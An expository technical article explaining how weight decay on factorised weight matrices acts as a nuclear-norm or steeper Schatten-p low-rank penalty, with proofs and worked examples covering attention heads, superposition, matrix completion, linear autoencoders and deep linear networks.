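# Weight decay on factorised weights as an implicit low-rank penalty

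## Weight decay, matrix rank and superposition

Weight decay, a routine part of training a neural network, shrinks each weight (an adjustable number in the network) by a small fraction towards zero at every training step. Engineers first used it to reduce overfitting, where a network memorises its training data and does badly on anything new. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), large language models are often trained on each text only once, and in that setting weight decay now mainly keeps the optimisation stable.

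Weight decay also has a side effect in parts of a network that store a single linear map as a product of two or more matrices. Shrinking each matrix also penalises the product in a way that favours low rank, meaning that the map keeps a few independent directions and drops the others. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved a version of this for products of two matrices and measured it in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The effect matters for working out what a network represents, because networks often represent more properties of their input in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

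### Linear maps, singular values and rank

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the input (x, y) to (2x + y, x + 2y). The input (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), which is three times as long in the same direction, and the input (1, −1) is unchanged. Every other input is a weighted sum of these two, so the factors 3 and 1, called the singular values of W, determine how much W stretches any input.

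Every matrix has a description of this kind, the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and S holds the stretching factors, which are never negative. The input and output directions coincide in the example, but they usually differ.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. W has singular values 3 and 1, so its rank is 2. Replacing the 1 with 0 gives a matrix whose rows are both (1.5, 1.5). This matrix still sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), but it sends (1, −1) to (0, 0). The output no longer contains whatever the difference between x and y encoded, and no later layer can recover that information from it.

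Singular values in trained networks are rarely exactly zero, so the number of non-zero ones is not very informative. Kobayashi and colleagues instead use a pseudo-rank, which is the number of largest singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum of all of them, divided by the total number of singular values. For singular values (3, 1, 0.1), the sum is 4.1 and the first two add up to 4, or about 98% of it, so the pseudo-rank is 2/3.

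### Three ways to measure a matrix

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, or equivalently of squared singular values. For W above, both sums are 10 (4 + 1 + 1 + 4 and 3² + 1²). The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, a tutorial by Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), describes the Schatten family, which includes both norms. The Schatten-p penalty is the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power p. (The Schatten norm proper takes the p-th root of that sum.) With p = 2 the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, and with p = 1 it is the nuclear norm. As p falls towards 0, every non-zero singular value counts as nearly 1, so the total approaches the rank.

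| Measure | Value for (3, 1, 0.1) | Share due to the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Frobenius norm (p = 2) | 10.01 (the norm itself is 3.16) | 0.1% |
| Nuclear norm (p = 1) | 4.1 | 2.4% |
| Schatten-p penalty, p = 1/2 | 3.05 | 10.4% |
| Rank (the limit p → 0) | 3 | 33.3% |

The right-hand column matters most. The smallest singular value adds almost nothing to the squared Frobenius norm, so removing it barely reduces the penalty. The lower the power, the more removing it reduces the penalty.

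The difference also appears in the penalties' slopes. The slope of σ² is 2σ, which shrinks to zero with σ, so a squared penalty has little effect on singular values that are already small. The slope of σ stays at 1 for every positive σ. Suppose we fit a matrix by least squares to a target with singular values (3, 1, 0.1), with a penalty of strength 0.2. Penalising half the squared Frobenius norm divides each value by 1.2, giving (2.5, 0.83, 0.083), so the matrix still has rank 3. Penalising the nuclear norm subtracts 0.2 from each value, stopping at zero, which gives (2.8, 0.8, 0) and rank 2. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) replaces the squared Frobenius penalty of ordinary weight decay with the nuclear norm. The resulting language models, with 124 to 500 million parameters, compress better at the same validation loss.

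Powers below 1 penalise small singular values even more strongly. However, the nuclear norm (p = 1) is convex, meaning that its value for the average of two matrices is never more than the average of its values for each, and Balzano and colleagues note that it is the tightest convex relaxation of the rank. Below p = 1 the penalty is no longer convex, and an optimiser can get stuck in poor solutions that the penalty itself created.

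### The L2 penalty and weight decay

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights to that loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. For a single matrix, this sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and penalising it shrinks the singular values without changing the rank.

Under plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty and weight decay are the same thing. Each step moves the weights θ against the gradient, the slope of the loss, by a learning rate η. The penalty adds λθ to the gradient, so the step becomes

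θ ← θ − η(gradient + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − η · gradient.

The factor (1 − ηλ) is weight decay. For years software libraries treated the two names as interchangeable.

An L2 penalty and weight decay have different effects under Adam, the optimiser whose variants are used to train most language models. Adam keeps a running estimate of the typical size of each weight's gradients and divides that weight's step by it. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, noted that when the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull too. Take two weights, both equal to 1, with typical gradients of 10 and 1, and let λ = 0.1. The pull towards zero is roughly 0.1/10 = 0.01 on the first weight and 0.1/1 = 0.1 on the second, so the penalty has much less effect on weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter fixed this with AdamW, which uses decoupled weight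 decay. Adam makes its scaled step on the loss alone, and then every weight shrinks by the same fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Han and colleagues give λ = 0.1 as the usual default in language-model pretraining. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 63% of its size over some 33,000 steps.

It is harder to say what AdamW minimises. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 strength reproduces its steps. If Adam's divisors stayed fixed, the decay would amount to an L2 penalty that multiplies each squared weight by a factor proportional to its divisor, but real divisors change at every step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, studied a different idealised case, full-batch training that converges. In that case, AdamW converges to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss while keeping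 every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 the range is −10 to 10, and a matrix with all its entries in that range can have any rank. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) concludes that in attention, limits on individual weights restrain a product of matrices only indirectly.

So a theorem about the L2 penalty doesn't automatically apply to AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that AdamW converges to a stationary point of a loss with an L2 penalty of some other strength. I'd put more weight on their measurements, since they found that rank fell in models they trained with AdamW. Muon, a newer optimiser that scales the update of a whole matrix at once, needs separate evidence. According to *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), decoupled decay in Muon caps the largest singular value at 1/λ, and a full-rank matrix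 can satisfy that cap too.

### Where networks multiply matrices directly

Most layers of a network put an activation function between one matrix and the next, which stops the two from merging into a single matrix. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without an activation function between them, the weights are factorised, meaning the network stores A and B but applies only the end-to-end matrix W = ABᵀ. If the factors are also balanced (AᵀA = BᵀB), the L2 penalty on A and B equals λ times the nuclear norm of W.

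The simplest case is the deep linear network, a chain of matrices with no activation functions. It can compute only what a single matrix can, and theorists like it because they can solve it mathematically.

Attention heads are the case that matters in practice. A transformer holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and each head moves information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates a head's work into two parts.

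The first part determines where the head attends. A matrix W_Q turns the current token's vector xᵢ into a query, and W_K turns the vector xⱼ of each token the head can attend to into a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The scores depend on the two matrices only through W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK product.

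The second part determines what the head copies. W_V turns each token's vector into a value, the head averages the values using those shares, and an output matrix W_O maps the result back to full width. The averaging combines values across tokens without mixing the coordinates within each vector, so W_O and W_V act as a single matrix, the OV product W_O W_V.

Both products have low rank by construction. Queries, keys and values often have 64 or 128 dimensions, while token vectors have hundreds to tens of thousands, so neither product's rank can exceed the smaller number. Weight decay can only lower it from there. The decay acts on the factors because nobody trains the products directly, and Elhage and colleagues call multiplying them out "horribly inefficient". However, many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the tokens' positions, which puts a rotation between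 W_Qᵀ and W_K. The OV product has no such rotation.

The remaining case is the encoder–decoder pair, in which an encoder W compresses an input x into a shorter vector h = Wx and a decoder maps h to an estimate of x. In a tied pair, the decoder's weights are Wᵀ, so the end-to-end matrix is WᵀW. A bias and a ReLU may follow this product, but nothing comes between its two factors.

### Features, superposition and interference

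Researchers also use the tied pair to study how networks store features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers a layer outputs). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small encoder–decoder pairs of this type on artificial features and found that the pairs could represent more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.

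*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of superposition with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, reading all three back with WᵀW gives (1, −1/2, −1/2). The two values of −1/2 are interference, the contribution of one feature to the read-out of another whose direction overlaps with it. A ReLU sets them to zero, which leaves (1, 0, 0) and recovers the original features exactly.

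With two features on, the read-outs are (1/2, 1/2, −1), so after the ReLU both active features are recovered at half strength. With all three on at equal strength, the arrows cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no features on.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs. This is a small drawback compared with the benefit of representing a third feature. Sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active, makes superposition worthwhile.

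*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and some decoder must recover every feature in the set to within a stated error. The overlap need not be harmful. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts, a little of one leaking into the read-out of the other improves the reconstruction.

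Language models benefit from sharing dimensions between features because they must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*). Low rank is compatible with this sharing. The three arrows at 120° give a WᵀW of rank 2, but so do two features at right angles with the third left out. Experiments seem to disagree about whether weight decay encourages sharing. When Liu and colleagues increased it in a toy model, the number of represented features fell towards the number of dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues added it to a model of word co-occurrence, related words clustered in overlapping directions. Since weight decay favours few dimensions while training rewards representing many features, the question is which features the network keeps.

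## Two matrices: the L2 penalty becomes a nuclear norm

When a network stores W as a product ABᵀ, its errors depend only on W, but its L2 penalty depends on A and B. Many pairs of factors have the same product, and training favours those with smaller weights, so the effective penalty on W is the lowest L2 penalty over all pairs with ABᵀ = W. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, call such a minimum a representation cost. For two matrices, this cost is λ times the nuclear norm of W, and for three or more it is a harsher penalty.

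The effect appears even when the two factors are single numbers. Suppose a network stores the number 6 as a product ab, with the penalty (a² + b²)/2. Then 1 × 6 gives a penalty of 18.5, 2 × 3 gives 6.5, and √6 × √6 gives 6. No factorisation gives less than 6, because (a² + b²)/2 − ab = (a − b)²/2, which is never negative. Penalising the squares of two factors therefore amounts to penalising the absolute value of their product.

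### The proof

Let W be an m × n matrix of rank r, and let A and B have k columns each, with m and n rows. The number k is the inner dimension: the width of the hidden layer in a two-layer network, or the size of the queries, keys and values in an attention head. Write ‖A‖ for the Frobenius norm and ‖W‖∗ for the nuclear norm. If k is at least r, then

minimum of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A, B with ABᵀ = W equals ‖W‖∗.

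The proof has two halves. The first shows that no pair of factors gets below the nuclear norm. Take the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ and keep only the r non-zero singular values, so that U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length 1. Then UᵀWV = S, and the nuclear norm is the trace of S, the sum of its diagonal entries:

‖W‖∗ = tr(UᵀABᵀV) = tr((UᵀA)(VᵀB)ᵀ).

The last expression is the dot product of UᵀA and VᵀB, with each matrix read as one long list of numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never more than the product of the two lengths, so ‖W‖∗ ≤ ‖UᵀA‖ ‖VᵀB‖. Multiplying by Uᵀ projects the columns of A onto r perpendicular directions. A projection cannot make anything longer, so ‖UᵀA‖ ≤ ‖A‖, and likewise ‖VᵀB‖ ≤ ‖B‖. The inequality from the example with 6 then finishes the bound:

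‖W‖∗ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The second half of the proof is to find a pair that reaches the bound. Setting A = U√S and B = V√S splits each singular value evenly between the factors. Then ABᵀ = USVᵀ = W, and ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² both equal the sum of the singular values. If k is larger than r, the extra columns of A and B are zero.

These factors are balanced, since AᵀA = S = BᵀB. Every balanced pair reaches the minimum. If AᵀA = BᵀB, then WWᵀ = A(BᵀB)Aᵀ = A(AᵀA)Aᵀ = (AAᵀ)². The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, so here they are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, and their sum is ‖A‖². Conversely, a pair that reaches the minimum must be balanced. Equality at every step requires that UᵀA = VᵀB and that the projections shorten neither A nor B, so AᵀA = BᵀB.

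Take again the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose nuclear norm is 3 + 1 = 4. A network could store it as the product of A = W and B = I (the identity matrix), for a penalty of (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Shrinking A and enlarging B until their norms match lowers the penalty to √10 × √2 ≈ 4.47. It falls to 4 only when each factor has singular values √3 and 1, as when both have rows of about (1.37, 0.37) and (0.37, 1.37).

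The width condition k ≥ r is needed because ABᵀ has rank at most k, so no pair of factors can produce W when k < r. Increasing the width beyond r doesn't lower the penalty on W, but it does affect where training can get stuck.

The factor of one half also matters when comparing papers, because a penalty of λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), without the half, corresponds to 2λ‖W‖∗. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the half in their abstract and still give λ‖W‖∗, but they include it in their theorems.

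So far this concerns the best possible factors, and training might in principle settle on others. Kobayashi and colleagues rule this out for any point where training under the L2 penalty comes to rest. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, with its sign reversed, so that G points in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. At a stationary point the pull of the loss and the pull of the penalty cancel in each factor:

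λA = GB and λB = GᵀA.

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing the second and multiplying by B gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB, so AᵀA = BᵀB and the factors are balanced. Gradient descent also approaches balance well before it converges, which matters for attention layers. They also prove that A and B form a local minimum exactly when they are balanced and W is a local minimum of the loss plus λ‖W‖∗ among matrices of rank k or less. Although the two problems have the same local minima, an optimiser working on A and B can follow a different path from one working on W and end at a different minimum.

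### Where the identity comes from

Researchers first used the identity to predict which films people would like. *Spectral Regularization Algorithms for Learning Large Incomplete Matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes the Netflix competition data as a table of about 480,000 viewers by 18,000 films. The average viewer had rated about 200 films, so only about 1.2% of the 8.6 billion entries were known, and the task was to fill in the rest.

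The usual method assumed that a few tastes explain most ratings. It gave each viewer and each film a list of k numbers, for example one per genre, and predicted each rating from the dot product of the two lists. The table of predictions therefore has rank at most k. But when some ratings are missing, finding the best rank-k fit is a hard problem with many local minima.

*Maximum-Margin Matrix Factorization* (Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola, 2004) proposed letting the lists be as long as necessary and penalising the squares of their entries. By the identity, this penalises the nuclear norm of the table, which makes the problem convex for any convex loss. *Rank, Trace-Norm and Max-Norm* (Srebro and Shraibman, 2005), which later work often cites for the identity, explains that a rank limit restricts how many numbers each list has, while the nuclear norm restricts how large the lists are on average.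 As an example of what this allows, *Fast Maximum Margin Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Prediction* (Rennie and Srebro, 2005) describes one strong factor for how violent a film is, somewhat weaker ones for comedy and drama, and faint ones for the scenery and the music.

The 2004 method relied on general-purpose convex solvers, which could handle about a hundred viewers and a hundred films. Rennie and Srebro replaced them with gradient-based training on the two factors. The nuclear norm has a kink wherever a singular value reaches zero, which makes good descent directions hard to find, whereas the sum of squares is smooth everywhere. The problem is no longer convex in the factors, but on small tables their solutions came very close to those of the convex solver, and the factors they found always had the smallest possible norm for their product. Their method could complete a table of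 30,000 viewers by 1,648 films in about 15 hours on a single processor.

Their method is essentially a two-matrix linear network with an L2 penalty. In their tests on a 100 by 100 table, an inner dimension of 20 to 40, depending on the strength of the penalty, did nearly as well as the full 100.

Mazumder and colleagues optimised the product directly. Their algorithm fills the gaps in the table with its current guesses, computes the singular value decomposition, subtracts λ from every singular value (stopping at zero), and repeats. It fitted a matrix of rank 95 to the full Netflix training set in 3.3 hours. They note that the problem of optimising the product has the same solution as the factorised problem when the inner dimension equals the table's smaller dimension.

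They also compare the nuclear norm with the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute values of coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They expect the nuclear norm to often predict better than a strict rank limit, because shrinking the singular values lets a model use more directions without fitting as much noise.

In film recommendation, people wanted low rank because they had good reason to think that a few tastes drive most ratings. Attention layers have the same factorised form for other reasons, and Kobayashi and colleagues describe the loss of rank there as an unintended side effect.

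### Which directions a two-layer network keeps

The simplest network with this structure has two layers and no activation function. Let the columns of X be the inputs and the columns of Y the desired outputs. Training minimises

½‖Y − ABᵀX‖² + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

Assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that XXᵀ = I: the input coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same overall size. Expanding the square then gives

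½‖Y − WX‖² = ½‖W − M‖² + a constant, where M = YXᵀ.

M contains the correlation of every output with every input. Each singular value s of M measures how strongly one direction in the input predicts one direction in the output. By the identity for the penalty, the problem becomes minimising ½‖W − M‖² + λ‖W‖∗.

If we expand the square again, the terms ½‖W‖² and λ‖W‖∗ depend only on the singular values of W, so its singular directions affect only its dot product with M. By von Neumann's trace inequality, that dot product is largest, for given singular values, when W has the same singular directions as M, in the same order. The best W therefore shares these directions, and the problem splits into minimising ½(σ − s)² + λσ over σ ≥ 0 separately for each singular value s of M.

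The slope of this expression is σ − s + λ. If s is larger than λ, the slope is zero at σ = s − λ. If s is λ or less, the slope is never negative for σ ≥ 0, so the best choice is σ = 0. Both cases fit in one formula:

σ = max(s − λ, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding, and it is the subtraction step in the algorithm of Mazumder and colleagues. If the network stores W as a single matrix, the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖², and setting the slope σ − s + λσ to zero gives σ = s/(1 + λ). The table compares the two solutions for λ = 0.4. The last column gives the best fit of rank at most 3 with no penalty. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which Balzano and colleagues review, this fit keeps the three largest singular values unchanged.

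| Target s | Factorised weights | Single matrix | Rank limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Rank | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The factorised network drops two directions that the single matrix keeps and weakens the other three. The strongest falls from 1.0 to 0.6, a loss of 40%, while another falls from 0.6 to 0.2, a loss of two thirds. A direction just above the threshold keeps a weight so small that it has little effect on the output.

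Kobayashi and colleagues trained a pair of 5 × 5 matrices on these five targets by gradient descent. Each singular value fell linearly as λ increased, then stayed at zero. Their derivation uses half the squared error, which puts the threshold at λ, but their figure caption gives the loss as the full squared error. For that loss the threshold would be λ/2, and λ = 0.4 would give singular values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

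Following one direction through training helps explain the threshold. Let the factors contribute a and b to it, so that the network's singular value is ab. The gradient of the loss pushes a up in proportion to (s − ab)b, and the penalty pulls it down in proportion to λa. While a and b are small and equal, the net push is about (s − λ)a. The direction grows if s is above λ and shrinks towards zero otherwise, because a small b passes only a small gradient to a. By contrast, a single weight w receives the full push s and no pull from the penalty at w = 0, so it always moves away from zero.

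This also means that a factorised network with all its weights at zero never starts learning, because each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, which is zero. Rennie and Srebro noted this stationary point in their method. Zero weights are the solution when every s is λ or less, so the network in the table outputs only zeros when λ is 1 or more.

If the network has fewer hidden units than there are targets above λ, it keeps only the largest targets, up to the number of hidden units. With two hidden units, the network in the table would keep 0.6 and 0.4 from the top two targets and drop the other three, including one above λ.

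### The rule for any smooth loss

Language models don't train on squared error, and their inputs are not whitened. The two conditions at a stationary point, λA = GB and λB = GᵀA, hold for any smooth loss, however, and they are enough to give a general rule. Substitute the balanced factors A = U√S and B = V√S. (A rotation of the hidden units, if there is one, cancels from both sides.) For every direction that W keeps, with output direction u and input direction v, this gives

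Gv = λu and Gᵀu = λv.

So u and v are also singular vectors of the gradient, with singular value λ. Training stops where a small increase in W along each retained singular direction would reduce the loss by as much as it would add to the penalty.

Let u and v be a pair of unit vectors for a direction that W does not use, and let g = uᵀGv be the rate at which the loss falls as uvᵀ is added to W. Suppose the network has a spare hidden unit whose weights are zero in both factors. Setting its weights to εu in A and εv in B, for small ε, adds ε²uvᵀ to W. This lowers the loss by about ε²g and raises the penalty by (λ/2)(ε² + ε²) = λε². If g were larger than λ, this change would lower the loss plus penalty, so the network would not be at a minimum. At a minimum, therefore, no singular value of the loss gradient is above λ.

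In the worked example, G is M − W, so its singular values are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The three kept directions have singular values equal to λ, the direction with a target of 0.4 is exactly on the boundary, and the direction with a target of 0.2 is below it. For a single matrix, the corresponding condition is λW = G, which places no upper limit on the gradient and has no cut-off.

The upper limit depends on having a spare hidden unit. With only two hidden units, the dropped target of 0.6 leaves a gradient of 0.6, well above λ, because the network has no unit left to represent another direction. The same can happen in an attention head that uses all of its dimensions. The directions it keeps still satisfy the rule, but it may have dropped the others because it lacked dimensions for them, not because of the penalty.

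If the loss is convex in W, then conversely any W that satisfies the rule is a global minimum. Every local minimum with a spare hidden unit is then a global one, which helps explain why Rennie and Srebro had so little trouble with local minima. Srebro and colleagues had already found a version of the rule in 2004. The dual of their convex problem assigns one number to each known rating. The matrix of these numbers has no singular value above 1, and the optimal predictions use only the directions where the singular value is exactly 1.

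A training loss is usually an average over examples, so a direction that helps on one input in a thousand contributes only a thousandth of that help to g. A rare feature therefore survives only if it reduces the loss a great deal when it occurs. The value of g also depends on the rest of the network. If another head or layer already supplies the same information, the direction can reduce the loss only a little further, and g can fall below λ even though the feature is important.

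### Rotations and principal directions

A surviving direction need not correspond to a feature a person would recognise. Rotating the inputs or outputs of W leaves its singular values, and therefore its nuclear norm, unchanged. The penalty is therefore the same for a direction that represents "this text is in French" as for an equally strong one that mixes French with three other properties. If two features have the same target strength s, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span fit equally well, and the network keeps the plane as a whole.

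Rotating the k hidden dimensions also leaves the network's function and penalty unchanged, because AO and BO have the same product and the same norms as A and B for any rotation O. A researcher therefore learns little from what a single hidden unit responds to.

Linear autoencoders seem to be an exception. These are encoder–decoder pairs, here W₁ and W₂, with no activation function. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, studied the loss

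‖X − W₂W₁X‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

Neither term has a half, and halving the whole expression gives the convention used above with the same λ.

Kunin and colleagues started from a surprising claim in a 2018 paper, that a trained linear autoencoder reveals the principal directions of its data, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Training without a penalty can determine only the space that the top k principal directions span, because inserting any invertible matrix after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder leaves the output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues found that the paper's code used an L2 penalty, which the theorem did not include. The 2018 paper's author retracted the theorem after hearing from them.

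The penalty removes most of the freedom in choosing the factors, because stretching the hidden layer in one factor and compressing it in the other raises the sum of squares. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain. The encoder and decoder are also transposes of each other at every stationary point, so training an untied pair leads to the tied form.

Let σ² be the sum of squares of the data along one principal direction, and let w be the fraction of that direction that the autoencoder reproduces. The halved loss is ½σ²(1 − w)² + λw, which is smallest at w = 1 − λ/σ², or at w = 0 if σ² is λ or less. The network therefore keeps the directions with σ² above λ, up to the width of the hidden layer, and shrinks the weaker of these more. An L2 penalty on the product W₂W₁ as a single matrix instead gives w = 1/(1 + λ/σ²), which never reaches zero.

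Kunin and colleagues confirmed the formula on synthetic data over a range of λ. They also trained autoencoders with nine hidden units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The decoder's singular directions matched the principal directions of the images only when the penalty applied to the separate factors.

However, the hidden units did not line up with the principal directions. The researchers recovered those directions only by computing a singular value decomposition of the decoder, which undoes the unknown rotation. These directions reflect the variance of the data and are perpendicular by construction, but real features often are not perpendicular.

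Suppose two properties of a text, each with a total sum of squares of 1, have a correlation of 0.8. The principal directions are their sum, with σ² = 1.8, and their difference, with σ² = 0.2. At λ = 0.4, the autoencoder keeps 78% of the sum and drops the difference. An input with only the first property, (1, 0), comes out as (0.39, 0.39), and so does an input with only the second. The output preserves what the two properties share but no longer distinguishes them, and no single direction represents either one.

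A modified penalty can determine the rotation. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each hidden unit its own penalty strength. They proved that at every local minimum, each hidden unit captures one principal direction, with the strongest direction in the unit with the lightest penalty, the second strongest in the unit with the next lightest, and so on.

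In Bao and colleagues' analysis, training quickly finds the right subspace, but the hidden units then rotate slowly into place along a narrow, almost flat valley in the loss. The larger the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the solution, the more slowly gradient descent converges. Their lower bound on this ratio is about 580 for ten directions with variances 10, 9, 8, ..., 1, and under 3 for three directions with variances 3, 2 and 1. The reconstruction error barely changes during the rotation, so a levelled-off training curve is almost no evidence that the hidden units have lined up. Bao and colleagues got much faster alignment only by adding a term to the update rule that rotates the hidden units directly.

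## Deep linear networks: more layers, a harsher penalty

When a deep linear network has three or more matrices, an L2 penalty on the factors no longer amounts to the nuclear norm of the end-to-end matrix W. With L matrices, the equivalent penalty on W is

(λL/2) × Σ σ^(2/L),

where the sum runs over the singular values σ of W. For L = 2 this is λ times the nuclear norm. For larger L it is a Schatten-p penalty with p = 2/L, which is below 1, so the penalty is non-convex and very steep near zero. As λ rises, a weak direction fades out gradually in a two-matrix network, but in a deeper one it drops out abruptly.

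### From two factors to many

The proof for many factors follows from the one for two. Take the factorisation of W with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each pair of neighbouring factors must have the smallest sum of squares for its own product, because otherwise a smaller pair could replace it. By the two-factor result, all neighbours are therefore balanced. For three factors this means W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ and W₂W₂ᵀ = W₃ᵀW₃, so

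WWᵀ = W₃W₂(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₂ᵀW₃ᵀ = W₃(W₂W₂ᵀ)²W₃ᵀ = (W₃W₃ᵀ)³.

With L factors, each singular value σ of W is the L-th power of a singular value of the last factor. Because the factors are balanced, the others have the same non-zero singular values. Each factor therefore has squared Frobenius norm Σ σ^(2/L), and applying weight decay of λ/2 to all L factors gives a total penalty of (Lλ/2) Σ σ^(2/L). As with two factors, every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the rank of W.

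*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) gives each layer its own penalty strength, and in its formulas W depends on these strengths only through their product. The effective λ is their geometric mean. If one layer has no weight decay, the effective penalty is zero, because that layer can grow while the others shrink and W stays the same.

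As L grows, the power 2/L falls towards 0, so the sum approaches the rank. For singular values (3, 1, 0.1), it is 4.1 for L = 2, 3.30 for L = 3 and 2.98 for L = 100. Ongie and Parhi average the squared weights over the layers, so their cost also approaches the rank. Ordinary weight decay sums them instead, so at a fixed λ the penalty for keeping a direction grows roughly as λL/2.

### One singular value at a time

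Take half the squared error and whitened inputs again, so that the problem splits into one problem for each target singular value s. With three matrices, the quantity to minimise is

½(s − σ)² + (3λ/2)σ^(2/3).

For σ above zero, the slope of the penalised loss is zero where s = σ + λσ^(−1/3). The right-hand side is very large near σ = 0, falls to a minimum of 4(λ/3)^(3/4), about 1.75λ^(3/4), and then rises. If s is below that minimum, the equation has no solution and the best choice is σ = 0. If s is above it, there are two solutions. The smaller is a local maximum of the penalised loss, and the larger is a local minimum.

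The local minimum at σ > 0 is lower than the objective's value at σ = 0 only when s is large enough. The two are equal when sσ − ½σ² = (3λ/2)σ^(2/3). Substituting the stationary condition for s reduces this to σ^(4/3) = λ, so σ = λ^(3/4) and s = 2λ^(3/4). When s passes 2λ^(3/4), the best solution jumps from 0 to λ^(3/4).

Kamber and Parhi derive the jump for every depth of three or more in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026). In the notation used here, the smallest surviving value is h = (λ(L − 2))^(L/(2L − 2)), and the cut-off for s is h(L − 1)/(L − 2). The table gives the results for λ = 0.1.

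| Depth L | Cut-off for s | Smallest σ kept | s = 1 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | no minimum | 0.900 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.896 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.890 | 0 | 0 |

Depth hardly affects the strong target. The slope of the penalty is λσ^(2/L − 1), which equals λ at σ = 1 whatever the depth. Adding layers increases the slope below σ = 1, so weak directions shrink more, and reduces it above σ = 1, so strong directions shrink less. For example, a target of 10 becomes 9.90 with two matrices and 9.95 with three.

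A two-matrix network can keep a direction at a small fraction of its target strength, but a three-matrix network either keeps at least half of that strength or drops the direction. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.4 and targets from 0.2 to 1.0, the two-matrix network kept three of the five directions. With three matrices, the cut-off is 1.006, which is above every target, so the best solution drops all five.

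### Zero becomes a local minimum

With three or more factors, training may not reach the best solution, because zero is a local minimum of the penalised loss. Suppose each of the L factors contributes a small amount ε to a direction the network does not yet use. The product grows by ε^L in that direction, which lowers the loss by about sε^L, while the penalty rises by (λL/2)ε². With two factors, both changes are proportional to ε², so the direction grows whenever s is above λ. With three or more, ε^L is much smaller than ε², so for small enough ε the penalty outweighs the gain, however large s is.

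For L = 3, λ = 0.1 and s = 0.4, the hill in the loss is at σ = 0.018, where each factor's singular value is about 0.26. Balanced factors shrink to zero if σ starts below 0.018, and grow until σ reaches 0.24 if it starts between those two values.

Training can therefore permanently lose a useful direction. Suppose a topic disappears from the training data, so its target falls from 0.4 to 0. At a learning rate of 0.01, σ falls from 0.24 to 0.018 in fewer than 900 steps. If the topic returns after that, the three-matrix network continues to shrink the direction, even though keeping it would give a lower penalised loss, whereas a two-matrix network would relearn it.

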